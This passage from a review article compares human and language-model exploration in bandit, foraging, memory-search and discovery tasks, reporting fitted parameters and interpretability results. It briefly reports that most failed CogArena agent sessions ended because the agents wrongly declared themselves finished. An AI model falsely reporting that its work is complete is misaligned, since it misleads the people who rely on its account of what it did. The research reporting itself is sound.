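| o3-mini, low effort | 1.20 | 0.38 | 14% | 11.9 |
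| o3-mini, high effort | 2.56 | 0.42 | 85% | 14.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking off | 0.36 | 0.15 | 20% | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking on | 1.10 | 0.45 | 32% | 15.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.61 | 0.59 | over 99% | 14.0 |

The experimenters could vary the amount of thinking in five models. More thinking raised the uncertainty bonus in all five and made choices follow the scores more closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash's bonus ended up almost exactly at the human average. GPT-4o-mini's stayed far below it, while those of DeepSeek-V3 and o3-mini reached more than twice the human value.

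People varied widely around their average. The fitted standard deviation of $\varphi$ between people was 0.85, which implies that about one person in ten avoided uncertain machines. Repeated runs of a single model varied much less, so a model can match the average person without reproducing the range of strategies in a group of people.

Thinking also increased regret in three of the five models, probably because they explored more than was worthwhile in a ten-round game. After a first reward of 10, trying the other machine lowers the expected reward for that round by 9.1 points. Even if that pull revealed both averages exactly, being able to switch would add only about 1.1 points in each of the eight remaining rounds, or 8.9 in total. A player who knew how widely the machines vary would therefore keep playing the first one. With a lower first reward, trying the second machine would be worthwhile.

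All of these differences in regret amount to less than one wrong choice per game. When Zhang and colleagues extended the same task to 300 rounds, the models with the most reasoning had about as little regret as UCB. There were no human data of that length for comparison.

### Three hundred rounds with drifting payoffs

Thinking helped much more in the drifting task. It cut the regret of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 3,686 points to 1,504, and that of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 2,551 to 1,551. Regret was 1,532 points for DeepSeek-R1, 1,509 for people and 2,308 for UCB.

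People and three of the thinking models are effectively tied on these numbers, although Zhang and colleagues describe people as having the lowest regret. The standard errors range from 125 points for people to 247 for DeepSeek-R1, partly because each model had only 15 runs. The results do show that people did far better than the same kinds of model answering without thinking. GPT-4o-mini was still well behind after thinking aloud, with a regret of 2,473 points.

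The results for the fitted uncertainty bonus, $\varphi$, differ from those for regret. People had a $\varphi$ of 0.88, while every model had a negative value, from −2.5 for DeepSeek-R1 to −10.5 for GPT-4o-mini thinking aloud. Zhang and colleagues conclude that even the thinking models showed almost no directed exploration.

This conclusion calls for caution because UCB's fitted value was −10.0. UCB adds a bonus for uncertainty by construction, so a negative value cannot mean that a player ignores uncertainty altogether. The value is probably negative because UCB counts pulls and assumes fixed payoffs. It gives little bonus to an arm it tried thirty times long ago, even though that arm has become uncertain again. UCB therefore leaves the arm alone, which the choice model records as avoiding uncertainty. A language model that assumed fixed payoffs would get the same score. The models' prompt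 mentioned "uncertain rewards over time" but did not explain that the averages would drift.

The human value of $\varphi$ also depends on the rest of the formula. When Zhang and colleagues left out the perseveration term, it fell from 0.88 to 0.16, which is hard to distinguish from zero. Under the fitted assumptions, the standard deviation settles at about 2.2 points for an arm that a player chooses every round and climbs to about 9.3 for an arm left alone long enough. With $\varphi$ at 0.88, this difference gives the neglected arm a bonus of about 6.2 points. But the habit of repeating the last choice is worth 5.5 points, which nearly cancels that bonus. Without a separate term for the habit, the estimate of $\varphi$ reflects only the small difference between the two.

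Evidence that doesn't depend on $\varphi$ also suggests that people and models behaved differently. Zhang and colleagues tracked how often each player chose the arm with the highest average payoff so far. This share stayed fairly steady for people, but for the models it peaked around round 50 and then fluctuated. UCB had a similar early peak. The models seem to have settled on an arm as if its payoff were fixed, then become less committed to it after enough results contradicted that assumption.

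### Temperature and apparent randomness

A low $\beta$ suggests that a player chooses partly at random, and for a language model the obvious source of randomness is the sampling temperature. Zhang and colleagues tested this by running the three basic models at low, default and high temperatures with the same prompts. The fitted values barely changed in either task, and the models' exploration did not change systematically.

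If these models looked random because their words were sampled randomly, a lower temperature should have raised $\beta$. Much of the apparent randomness is therefore probably systematic behavior that the formula doesn't describe, such as a preference for a particular label. In an extreme example, Binz and Schulz ran GPT-3 at temperature zero, where its answers were deterministic, and their analysis still found what they called a rudimentary form of random exploration.

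Wang and colleagues also varied the temperature, from 0 to 2, and top-p, a setting that removes the least likely words before the model picks one. When two arms were equally good, the models still stuck to one of them under most settings. Earlier human participants had divided their choices about evenly, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points between people. At temperature zero, Gemini 2.5 chose the first arm 61 percent of the time on average, but the standard deviation was 44 points because in most runs it almost always chose the same arm.

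The exception was Gemini at a temperature of 2 when one arm was clearly better. It switched after 51 percent of unrewarded rounds and 32 percent of rewarded ones, and its score fell from 74 to 50, the score expected from choosing at random.

One possible reason for the weak effect elsewhere is that the models were very sure of their answers. Doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 takes the square root of the odds between two answers. Odds of 999 to 1 become about 32 to 1, so the model still gives the more likely answer 97 percent of the time. This won't hold for every model, since the small Llama model in *DORA Explorer* did explore more at a temperature of 1.5. But a higher temperature spreads choices without regard to which arm is uncertain, so it cannot produce directed exploration by itself.

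### Why o3-mini seems to explore both too much and too little

In the short task, o3-mini at high effort had more than twice the human uncertainty bonus. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a second model to the choices, and by that measure o3-mini explored too little.

The second model, QCARE, comes from Ding, Feng and Rong (2022), in *A Behavioral Model for Exploration vs. Exploitation*. It gives arm $i$ the score

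$$\theta_i(t) = \hat\mu_i(t) + \frac{\epsilon_{it}}{(k_i(t)+1)^{\alpha}}$$

and picks the arm with the highest score. Here $\hat\mu_i$ is essentially the arm's average reward, $k_i$ is its number of pulls, and $\epsilon_{it}$ is a fresh random number from a standard bell curve. The parameter $\alpha$ sets how quickly the random part fades. After 99 pulls, it has shrunk to 40 percent of its original size if $\alpha$ is 0.2, to 10 percent if $\alpha$ is 0.5, and to 1 percent if $\alpha$ is 1.

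At $\alpha = 0.5$, QCARE is a version of Thompson sampling. Ding and colleagues prove that this value is the best as the number of rounds grows without limit. A lower value wastes pulls on inferior arms, and regret gets worse gradually. With a higher value, there is a small but persistent chance of getting stuck on the wrong arm, which makes regret grow almost linearly. In their simulations of arms that gave rewards 60 and 40 percent of the time, about 15 percent of runs with $\alpha = 2$ got stuck on the worse arm.

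Zhang and colleagues estimated an $\alpha$ above 0.5 for o3-mini and called this under-exploration. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash had values near zero, which counts as extreme over-exploration. Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest to 0.5, at 0.29 with thinking off and 0.39 with thinking on.

The two results for o3-mini are compatible, because $\varphi$ measures which arm a player favors, while $\alpha$ measures how soon the player stops trying arms that look worse. A player who checks the unknown machine once, picks the better of the two and never looks back will have a high value of both. QCARE has no term for uncertainty, so it cannot give credit for a well-aimed check. Other measures for o3-mini fit this pattern:

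| Measure | People | o3-mini, high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty bonus $\varphi$, short task | 1.08 | 2.56 |
| Perseveration bonus $\rho$, short task | 1.08 | 4.64 |
| Choices of the arm with the best average so far, short task | 89% | 95% |
| Uncertainty bonus $\varphi$, drifting task | 0.88 | −4.19 |

Someone using only the first row would call o3-mini more exploratory than people, and someone using only the third would call it less.

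The benchmark of 0.5 is also doubtful for short games. When Ding and colleagues simulated between 100 and 2,500 rounds, the value that earned the most was generally above 0.5, because players had less time to use what they learned. An $\alpha$ somewhat above 0.5 may therefore be sensible. QCARE also assumes rewards between 0 and 1, while rewards in Zhang and colleagues' tasks reached tens of points, and they do not mention rescaling them. Without rescaling, a random shock of about one point could almost never overturn a ten-point difference, so the fitting procedure would have to lower $\alpha$ toward zero to account for even a few odd choices. This may partly explain the near-zero values for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

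People aren't ideal explorers by this measure either. In Ding and colleagues' main experiment, 123 students played a two-armed bandit for 100 or 200 rounds and chose the arm with the better average only 65 percent of the time. Most had an $\alpha$ below the value that would have maximized their earnings. The same tendency appeared in replications and variants, which brought the total to 801 people, and it persisted when participants got practice rounds, higher pay or reminders of how many rounds remained. The researchers suggest that some people were accepting a lower average reward for less risk, while others were making mistakes.

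### Gathering evidence and using it

A newer experiment avoids some of these problems by scoring a player's search separately from their conclusion. In *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) gave people and models four buttons that each flash red or green. One button flashes red 90 percent of the time, and the other three flash red half the time. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then names the 90 percent button. In some rounds, up to three buttons are unavailable.

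Pressing a button earns nothing, so this isn't a trade-off between learning and reward. It tests only whether the player looks in the right place. The researchers calculated the best possible strategy, which names the correct button in 67.8 percent of games. They then split each player's shortfall into two parts:

- Sampling loss is the difference between the best strategy and a perfect reasoner who sees only the evidence that the player collected.
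- Inference loss is the difference between that perfect reasoner and the player's actual answers.

The 46 people who completed all 100 games were right about 61 percent of the time, about as often as the best model, GPT-5 mini. People lost more accuracy through poor inference (5.8 percentage points) than through poor sampling (1.5 points), while models using extended reasoning lost more through sampling (an average of 5.1 points) than through inference (2.9 points). Every model sampled worse than people, and the difference was statistically significant in all but one condition.

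Extended reasoning reduced inference loss by 10.9 points on average but sampling loss by only 3.0. Yet at least one model, the open gpt-oss-20b, wrote more in the sampling rounds (roughly 8,000 to 12,000 tokens) than for the final answer (2,000 to 5,000). People used a graphical version that blocked invalid choices, whereas models could name an unavailable button. This difference doesn't explain the pattern, because reasoning still helped inference more than sampling after Guiomar and colleagues removed the games with invalid presses.

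The best strategy in this task is to press the available button that seems most likely to be the right one. Each button starts with a 25 percent chance. One red flash raises it to 37.5 percent and a second to 52 percent, while a green flash on the first press cuts it to 6 percent. Pressing the leading button therefore either strengthens the evidence for it or quickly rules it out. A player who always pressed the least-tried button would score high on directed exploration but do worse at the task. People followed the best strategy more closely than the models did, especially when the leading button was unavailable and they had to find the next most likely one.

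## Foraging tasks and psychology test batteries

In a bandit with fixed payoffs, a player who has found the best arm can stay with it for good. But many real sources get worse with use. A berry bush empties as someone picks it, and each further page of search results tends to hold less that is new. Biologists call the resulting problem patch foraging. A forager must decide when to leave one source (a "patch") for another, and it collects nothing on the way. Unlike a bandit player, it can't compare its options side by side, because it has one patch in front of it and only a rough idea of the others.

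### When to leave a patch

The standard answer is the marginal value theorem, which the biologist Eric Charnov published in 1976. A forager should leave when the next harvest would bring in less than the average rate it can get from the environment overall, including travel time. Suppose that every patch yields 10, 8, 6, 4 and then 2 points, that each harvest takes one second, and that reaching a fresh patch takes $\tau$ seconds. A forager that always leaves after $n$ harvests earns, in points per second,

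$$R(n) = \frac{y_1 + y_2 + \dots + y_n}{n + \tau}$$

where $y_i$ is the yield of the $i$-th harvest. These are the rates for a short trip and a long one:

| Harvests before leaving | Points collected | Rate with 2 seconds of travel | Rate with 6 seconds of travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.33 | 1.43 |
| 2 | 18 | 4.50 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 24 | **4.80** | 2.67 |
| 4 | 28 | 4.67 | **2.80** |
| 5 | 30 | 4.29 | 2.73 |

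When travel takes two seconds, the forager should leave after three harvests. A fourth would yield 4 points in one second, less than the 4.8 points per second it can average by moving on. When travel takes six seconds, the best possible average is only 2.8 points per second, so the forager should take the fourth harvest but not the fifth, which yields 2 points. A longer trip lowers the average the forager can get by moving on, so it should accept poorer harvests before leaving.

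Experimenters can test this by changing the travel time, keeping the patches the same, and seeing whether the player stays longer when travel takes longer. People do stay longer. In *PET-measured human dopamine synthesis capacity and receptor availability predict trading rewards*, participants let the yield fall further before leaving when the next patch was far away, as the theorem predicts. They also responded to how fast the patches ran down. But they stayed longer than the optimum in every condition, which researchers call overharvesting. In *Differential patch-leaving behavior during probabilistic foraging in humans and gerbils*, the gerbils did not overharvest, but the people did, even though the experimenters had told them that trying to find every reward would hurt their results.

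Simonelli, Nuzzi and colleagues (2025), in *Human foraging strategies flexibly adapt to resource distribution and time constraints*, list several proposed explanations. One is that leaving too early lowers the average reward rate more than leaving too late. In the example with two seconds of travel, one harvest too few lowers the average by 0.30 points per second, while one too many lowers it by 0.13. A forager who is unsure of the yields should therefore lean towards staying. Kilpatrick, Davidson and El Hady (2020), in *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions*, add that even an ideal forager will stay too long in poor patches if it can't tell at first how rich a patch is. Some of people's apparent overstaying may therefore be a sensible response to uncertainty.

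The theorem also assumes that foraging never ends. Simonelli and colleagues had to work out a different optimum for their video game, in which players had 25 or 50 seconds to collect coins. Shortly before time runs out, players can't collect more coins by leaving for a new patch, however rich it is.

### A foraging test in the browser

The first test batteries for language models were written as text. CogBench, published in 2024, used written prompts to run seven psychology experiments on 35 models. People usually take such experiments on a web page, where they look at pictures and press keys for dozens of trials. *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) had agents take such experiments on a web page too.

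Their ten experiments cover learning, risk, economic games, two kinds of memory, perception, judgment, foraging, discovery and moral dilemmas. At every step, the agent received a screenshot and a list of the things it could click or type into. Four low-cost models (Google's Gemini 3 Flash, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B) took each experiment ten times through the same scaffold, for a total of 400 sessions. A script that pressed a random valid key on every trial also took each experiment ten times to provide a chance baseline.

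Fernandez and colleagues scored each session at three levels:

- Completion measures whether the agent reached the end and gave enough valid responses on the way.
- Accuracy compares the agent with the participants in the original study. An agent that matches the average participant gets 0.5.
- Behavioral signatures are patterns that the experiment reliably produces in people. A pattern earns 1 if it is statistically significant in the expected direction, 0.5 if only the direction is right, and 0 otherwise.

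The overall score gives these levels weights of 15, 35 and 50 percent. When a session ended too early to test a signature, the researchers left that signature out of the score instead of counting it as a failure.

In the foraging experiment, the agent makes 80 decisions to stay or leave, half with a low travel penalty and half with a high one. In 32 sessions, there was enough data to test whether the agent stayed more often when the penalty was high, and none showed a significant effect. The agents stayed on 96 percent of decisions, which left almost no room for a difference. They made the best choice under the theorem less often than the random script did, and they earned less reward. All four models had lower overall scores on this experiment than the script (24.9 to 30.2, against 32.6).

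This behavior looks more like the lock-in that occurs on bandits than like human overharvesting. People stay somewhat too long, but they adjust to the penalty for leaving. These agents almost never left, whether the penalty was small or large. Fernandez and colleagues point out that an agent has its own past actions in its prompt and "readily settles into a repeated policy." Repeating a choice may do no harm on a bandit if the first choice was good, but it must eventually do harm in a patch that runs down, where the agent can see the yield fall with each harvest.

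Low-cost models may not be representative, so the researchers also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model at the time, once on each experiment. Its overall foraging score was 77.7, compared with an average of 26.9 for the four low-cost models, so the failure isn't common to all language models. It is less clear whether Sol adjusted to travel costs. An agent that failed the travel-cost test and passed the other three would get Sol's signature score of 0.636, but some combinations of results that include passing the travel-cost test give the same score. One session is also weak evidence, because in 28 of the 40 pairings of a low-cost model with an experiment, the model's signature score was zero in some sessions and above zero in others.

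No people have taken CogArena's versions of the experiments. Its accuracy scores mostly rely on data from the original studies, but for foraging CogArena sets its own targets, because its travel costs work differently from those in the original. Nobody knows how many people would pass a significance test based on 80 of their own decisions. However, the finding that the agents earned less than a random script doesn't depend on human data.

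### Sessions that ended too soon

167 of the 400 sessions passed every completion check. Of the 233 that failed, 30 ran out of time, one ran out of steps, and the scaffold stopped 11 after ten failed actions in a row. The other 191 ended because the agent wrongly declared itself finished.

This count doesn't separate agents that misread a page from agents that gave up. In either case, stopping early affects how the other results should be interpreted. Qwen had only three foraging sessions with enough data to test the effect of travel cost, and the longer sessions may not be typical of those that ended early. A tester who looked only at final scores could also mistake an agent that stopped early for one that searched badly, and the two problems need different remedies.

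Sol completed nine of the ten experiments in full. Fernandez and colleagues attribute much of its lead in overall score to finishing experiments that the cheaper models abandoned. Sol also had a higher average signature score (0.656, against 0.490 in the other models' sessions with enough data), but it beat the best of the other four models on only four experiments.

### Grids and alchemy

Two other experiments in CogArena involve searching among many options. The grid bandit hides a reward under each tile of a grid and gives the player ten clicks in each of 11 blocks. In five of them, some tiles also hide a Kraken, which the player should avoid. In Tiny Alchemy, the player starts with four elements and combines them in pairs to discover new ones, with a limit of 200 attempts or 12 minutes.

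The table gives the number of sessions that passed each test, out of those with enough data for it.

| Test | Gemini | Kimi | GPT nano | Qwen | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging: stays more when travel is costly | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/9 | 0/3 | 0/32 |
| Foraging: follows the theorem more often than chance | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/40 |
| Grid: earns more than the grid's average | 10/10 | 5/5 | 2/10 | 3/9 | 20/34 |
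| Grid: clicks near tiles that paid well | 7/10 | 1/4 | 4/10 | 7/10 | 19/34 |
| Grid: rewards rise during a block | 9/10 | 2/4 | 5/10 | 1/10 | 17/34 |
| Grid: avoids the Kraken | 9/10 | 4/5 | 4/10 | 2/8 | 19/33 |
| Alchemy: finds working pairs more often than chance | 0/9 | 2/5 | 1/3 | 4/7 | 7/24 |
| Alchemy: rarely repeats a pair | 6/9 | none testable | none testable | 1/1 | 7/10 |

Gemini did well on the grid task. Qwen clicked near high-reward tiles just as often as Gemini, but its rewards rose during the block in only one session of ten. An agent that finds a decent tile early and stays near it would produce this pattern, though the table doesn't show whether Qwen did this. Every block has the same number of clicks, so the experiment, unlike the horizon task, can't test whether an agent explores more when it has more choices left.

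In Tiny Alchemy, Gemini usually avoided repeating itself but never found working pairs at a rate above chance, so a measure of novelty alone would have overrated its search. The other three models had better overall scores than Gemini, the reverse of the order in most of the experiments. Sol's single session scored 51.6, below the average of every low-cost model. All the models beat the random script's 25.4, but the script made only 80 attempts, so that comparison is rough.

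### Capacities and biases

An agent that doesn't behave like a person may be performing better. Fernandez and colleagues therefore labeled each of their 39 signatures as a capacity or a bias. A capacity is a pattern that an ideal player would also show, such as staying longer in a patch when the next one is harder to reach, so an agent that lacks it is performing worse. A bias is a pattern in which people depart from ideal play, or a preference that no standard of good play requires, so an agent can lack it without performing worse.

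In sessions with enough data, the agents reproduced human capacities in 31 percent of testable cases and human biases in 66 percent. The agents were slow for technical reasons and rarely showed human patterns in their response times, but excluding those patterns raises the capacity figure only to 36 percent.

These numbers don't show that agents copy human biases in exploration more readily than human skill. Only six of the signatures are biases, and none of them is about exploring. Four are preferences in moral dilemmas, such as saving the larger group, which every testable session showed. The other two are copying an opponent's last move and choosing the gamble with the higher average payoff. Every signature in the foraging, grid and alchemy experiments is a capacity, and the list leaves out people's known biases in exploration, such as overharvesting and repeating the last choice.

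An earlier version of the scoring gave agents credit for a high rate of staying in a patch, and they did better on that than on any other foraging measure. The researchers dropped that measure because a higher rate is better only up to the optimum, yet an agent that never left a patch would have scored well.

### Searching memory

People also seem to forage in their memories. When asked to name as many animals as they can in three minutes, they tend to list a run of related ones (cow, pig, goat), then switch to another group (shark, whale). Psychologists treat each group as a patch that yields fewer new names as the person uses it up. Scientific American's *Memory Foraging* describes an experiment by Thomas Hills in which most students switched groups when foraging models predicted they would. The students whose switches most closely matched the predictions named the most animals.

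Language models produce lists with the same structure. In *Emerging Human-like Strategies for Semantic Memory Foraging in Large Language Models*, Lacosse, Duarte and colleagues (2026) collected 699 human lists and had four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, continue lists from the same first animals. They calculated how often each group of animals followed each other group, and the human and model patterns had a correlation of 0.70. The main difference was that people changed groups at 55 percent of steps and the models at 40 percent.

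Lacosse and colleagues suggest that the models are more effective at exhausting a group before moving on. But the models had no time limit, and the researchers cut every list to 35 names, so there was no penalty for staying in a group or for switching. Without a penalty, there is no optimal rate to compare the two rates with.

Newer models also explore less widely than people do. Paris-Colombo, Cabral-Carvalho and Toro-Hernández (2026), in *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models*, compared 82 people with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They converted each list of animals into a path through a space where animals with similar meanings lie close together. People took larger steps, mixed large and small steps less predictably, and covered a wider area than any of the three models.

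Raising the temperature did not reliably close the gap. Claude's steps were most like people's at temperatures of 0.75 and 0.9, but its spread matched theirs only at 0.6. GPT-4o's lists were too narrow at every setting. The researchers conclude that no setting reproduced the whole human profile, although they describe Gemini at 0.6 as coming close. With 30 lists per setting, the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't prove a match. The models were also role-playing people in 30 occupations, which may have affected which animals they named. Still, people moved around more than the models in both experiments, which used different models and different measures.

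### Whether the process is alike

Similar lists can come from different processes. Psychologists have two main explanations for the human lists. In the first, people monitor how readily a group yields new names and leave it on purpose. In the second, they wander at random through a network of associations, and the groups appear because related animals have more links to each other. *Towards a path dependent account of category fluency* notes that existing models of the two explanations predict people's switches equally well. If so, the lists can't show which process produced them, in people or in language models.

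Researchers can also examine a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Lacosse and colleagues did this with the 70-billion-parameter Llama while it read lists of animals that people had produced. In its later layers, the average probability of another animal from the current group was 0.0035 when the person was about to stay in that group and 0.0008 when they were about to switch. The probability of an animal from a different group hardly changed. So the model had some information about when a person would switch, mostly in the form of a lower probability for the current group.

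They also trained a simple classifier on the activations to detect upcoming switches. On the real lists, it scored 0.57 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored at least 0.96 on the much easier problem of artificial lists with exaggerated differences between staying and switching.

Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026), in *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, came closer to the question by studying five small open models (2 to 9 billion parameters) as the models wrote their own lists. For four of the models, they used the Jacobian lens, a tool that translates activity in a middle layer into the words that this activity makes more likely. At each step, they took the 25 strongest words and counted how many were animals from the current group that the model had not yet named.

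As that count fell, the model became more likely to switch. In three of the four models, the count predicted switching better than the number of animals left in the whole group. Switching therefore depended mostly on how many animals the model had ready at that moment. General words connected with the next group, such as "water", also became more active before the model switched to it.

To test for cause and effect, Leckie and colleagues added a chosen pattern of numbers to the model's activations while it was writing, a method called steering. One pattern represented switching in general, regardless of which group came next. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, 29 percent of steps were switches without steering. Adding the pattern raised this to 70 percent, and subtracting it lowered it to 7 percent. Random patterns of the same size did not have this effect. Steering towards staying worked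 less well in one of the Llama models. In the example that the researchers print, it also made Gemma cycle repeatedly through the same few farm animals, although the prompt had asked for different ones.

These results are good evidence that small models have an internal state that is connected with switching and affects what they do. Activity along the switching pattern rises the longer a model stays in one group, as activity in two brain regions does in people.

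These results are weaker evidence that the models follow anything like the marginal value theorem. A system that always moves to a likely next word, and mostly avoids repeating itself, would also stop naming sea animals once it had listed the obvious ones. The theorem requires comparing the current patch with what is available elsewhere, taking into account how hard the alternatives are to reach. Nobody varied that difficulty in the animal-naming experiments. CogArena did, and its agents didn't respond to it. They were different models doing a very different task, so the results don't conflict, but they do suggest that we can't infer much from topic switching in a list about when an agent will leave a source that is running out. Leckie and colleagues leave open whether the parallels with people are deep or superficial.

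### Predicting what people choose

Instead of letting a model play, researchers can show it the record of a person's game and ask how likely it considered each of the person's choices. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, did this with Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from hundreds of experiments. It contains nearly 26 million responses from 208,021 participants and is about 3.5 times as large as its predecessor, Psych-101. The score is the average negative log-likelihood:

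$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(c_i \mid \text{instructions and record before } c_i)$$

where $c_i$ is the person's $i$-th response and $p$ is the probability that the model gave it. Lower is better. For a choice between two machines, guessing gives a score of 0.69, and a model that gives every actual choice a probability of 80 percent scores 0.22.

Binz and colleagues compared base models from the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families with their post-trained versions. The base model predicted people's behavior better in almost every pair, though the gap was small by the usual standards. Measured as Cohen's $d$, the difference in average score divided by the spread of the scores, the gap averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for reasoning models.

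The gap has also grown across generations of instruction-trained Qwen models, from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models became better at predicting people over the same period, so the widening comes from the later stage of training.

In experiments with a fixed set of options, Binz and colleagues found that models' most likely answers matched people's choices less often after post-training. The explanation therefore can't only be that post-training makes models more certain while people remain inconsistent, because greater certainty alone wouldn't change a model's most likely answer.

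The paper doesn't give a separate result for exploration. It puts most of the bandit tasks under reinforcement learning, with experiments on planning and adapting when rewards reverse. Other tasks in which people decide how much to sample before choosing are under risky choice. Post-training lowered the fit in every category, most of all in reasoning and the psychology of language. Post-trained models are therefore probably somewhat worse at predicting how people explore, but the category averages can't show whether the models predict too much exploration or too little.

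Further training can also improve the fit. Centaur, a model trained on the human choices in Psych-101, predicted people better than its base model did on tasks outside its training data ($d$ = 0.28). Researchers dispute how far this extends. Paris-Colombo and colleagues cite work by Schröder and colleagues in which Centaur stopped following human patterns when the experimenters reworded the items.

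Binz and colleagues added details about the person the model should predict, such as age, nationality and education, to the transcripts. This made almost no difference, with effects ranging from −0.02 to 0.02. This is a reason to doubt that a prompt describing the model as a person, like the one in Zhang and colleagues' bandit experiments, gives a good picture of any individual.

A model that predicts people's choices perfectly might still not act like a person. In the two-machine bandit from the previous section, people who got 10 points from their first pull had a 24 percent chance of trying the other machine next. A model that gives switching a probability of 24 percent predicts these choices as well as possible. But if the software always takes the model's most likely answer, it will never switch in this situation.

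Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities solves this for one choice, but not for a whole game. In Psych-201, the model makes every prediction from a real person's record, so a wrong prediction has no effect on the next one. An agent has to continue from its own record. Suppose a model slightly overestimates how often people repeat themselves. This makes each of its predictions a little less accurate, but if the model plays the game itself, it also repeats its first choice a little too often. The extra repetition in its record may make it still more likely to repeat, so a small error in prediction can grow into the kind of lock-in that occurs on bandit tasks.

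## Discovery games and question-asking tasks

A bandit player chooses from a given set of options, but a chemist has to think of compounds to test, and a doctor has to think of questions to ask. Researchers study this second kind of exploration with games in which players must invent things to try or work out what to ask.

### Combining elements

In Little Alchemy 2, a commercial video game, players combine elements in pairs, as they do in CogArena's Tiny Alchemy. They start with water, fire, earth and air, and can make steam, for example, by combining water and fire. The full game has 720 elements and 259,560 possible pairs, of which only 3,452 work. All ten opening pairs work, but the success rate falls as the collection grows, so trying pairs at random soon stops being useful.

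In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively*, Pan, Xie and Wilson (2025) gave five models 500 attempts per game and compared their play with records of 29,493 human players.

| Player | Average number of elements found |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25 |
| GPT-4o | 35 |
| People | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 |
| o1 | 177 |

The two models that beat people, R1 and OpenAI's o1, are the two trained to reason at length before answering. However, the comparison is unfair to people because the human figure covers up to 500 attempts per player, and most people stopped long before that. Players made 4.69 million attempts in total, or about 159 each. In the one R1 game that Pan and colleagues describe in detail, the model had 48 elements at attempt 200, which is close to the human pace. Because people stopped early, GPT-4o's shortfall is probably larger than the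 table suggests, but o1's lead is too large for early stopping to fully explain.

### Uncertainty and empowerment

A player can choose an element because she has rarely used it, or because it is likely to lead to many others. In this game, combinations with "human" lead to 83 new elements, while those with "alien" lead to one. Choosing actions for the possibilities they open is called empowerment. Empowerment has no equivalent in an ordinary bandit, where pulling an arm never adds a new arm.

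For a pair of elements $A$ and $B$, the empowerment value is

$$E(A,B) = P(A \text{ and } B \text{ combine}) \times \sum_i P(\text{the result is } i)\, E_i$$

where $E_i$ is the empowerment of element $i$. Suppose we measure $E_i$ by the number of elements that $i$ leads to. A pair with a 20 percent chance of producing "human" is then worth 0.2 × 83 = 16.6, while a pair with a 90 percent chance of producing "alien" is worth only 0.9. A player who cares about empowerment will try the first pair, although it will probably fail.

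Pan and colleagues took these values from a neural network that an earlier study of the human players had used. For uncertainty they used a formula much like the bonus in UCB:

$$U_e = \sqrt{\frac{\log T}{t_e + 1}}$$

where $T$ is the number of attempts and $t_e$ is how often the player has chosen element $e$. They then estimated how strongly each quantity predicted a player's choices. People gave weight to both. Most of the models gave almost no weight to empowerment and relied on uncertainty, while o1 gave more weight to both than people did.

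At a higher temperature, the other models repeated fewer failed pairs, but most of the new pairs they tried also failed. Their uncertainty weights rose, probably because choosing more randomly reaches more of the rarely used elements, and their empowerment weights did not detectably change. Prompting GPT-4o to check its past attempts and think about future combinations brought its average to 43 elements, about the human level, but the improvement could be due to chance.

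An element's empowerment value rises during the game when the element has just produced something new and falls slightly when it has just failed. A player who keeps returning to whatever worked recently will therefore seem to be seeking empowerment, even if she hasn't thought about what the elements might lead to.

### Whether the models decide too early

The "too fast" in the paper's title refers partly to what happens inside the network. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, each working on the output of the one below. For each layer of the 70-billion-parameter Llama, Pan and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the layer's activity as separate units that are easier to interpret. They looked for the unit that best matched each quantity.

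Uncertainty showed up most strongly in layer 2 of 80 (correlation 0.73), and empowerment in layer 72 (0.55). The unit that best predicted the model's choice was in layer 1. The researchers suggest that the model makes its decision before it has processed empowerment.

This is weak evidence for an early decision. The model runs through all 80 layers before it produces a word, and later layers can override the output of earlier ones. Because this model chose mostly by uncertainty, any early unit that tracks uncertainty will also predict its choices, whether or not the model has made a choice by that layer. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the peaks were at layer 7 for uncertainty, 15 for the choice and 22 for empowerment. Empowerment again peaked last, but the choice no longer peaked in the earliest layers.

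Switching off the empowerment unit in the larger model reduced the already small weight that the model gave to empowerment, so the unit does affect behavior, but doing the same in the smaller model made almost no difference. Switching off the uncertainty unit in the larger model made most of its answers invalid, which suggests that the unit does more than track uncertainty. Strengthening the empowerment unit did not improve play.

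"Too fast" is easier to defend as a description of the written reasoning. Over the first 150 attempts, R1 wrote far more than GPT-4o and went back and forth between possible pairs and past results, while GPT-4o moved quickly to a choice. Writing also lets a model get around the order of its layers, because it processes its own words again from layer 1. This could explain why the reasoning models did better, but Pan and colleagues did not examine the internals of R1 or o1, which differ from the other models in many ways.

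### The value of a question

In Collaborative Battleship, one player (the Captain) tries to sink ships hidden on an eight-by-eight grid. On each turn, the Captain either fires at a square or asks a yes-or-no question of a partner (the Spotter) who can see the ships. A game allows 40 shots and 15 questions. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, recorded 126 games between 42 people and then had language models play.

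They scored each question by its expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the Captain's uncertainty about the board. The unit is the bit, the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. If the true answer is "yes" with probability $p$ and the Spotter gives the wrong answer with probability $\varepsilon$, the gain is

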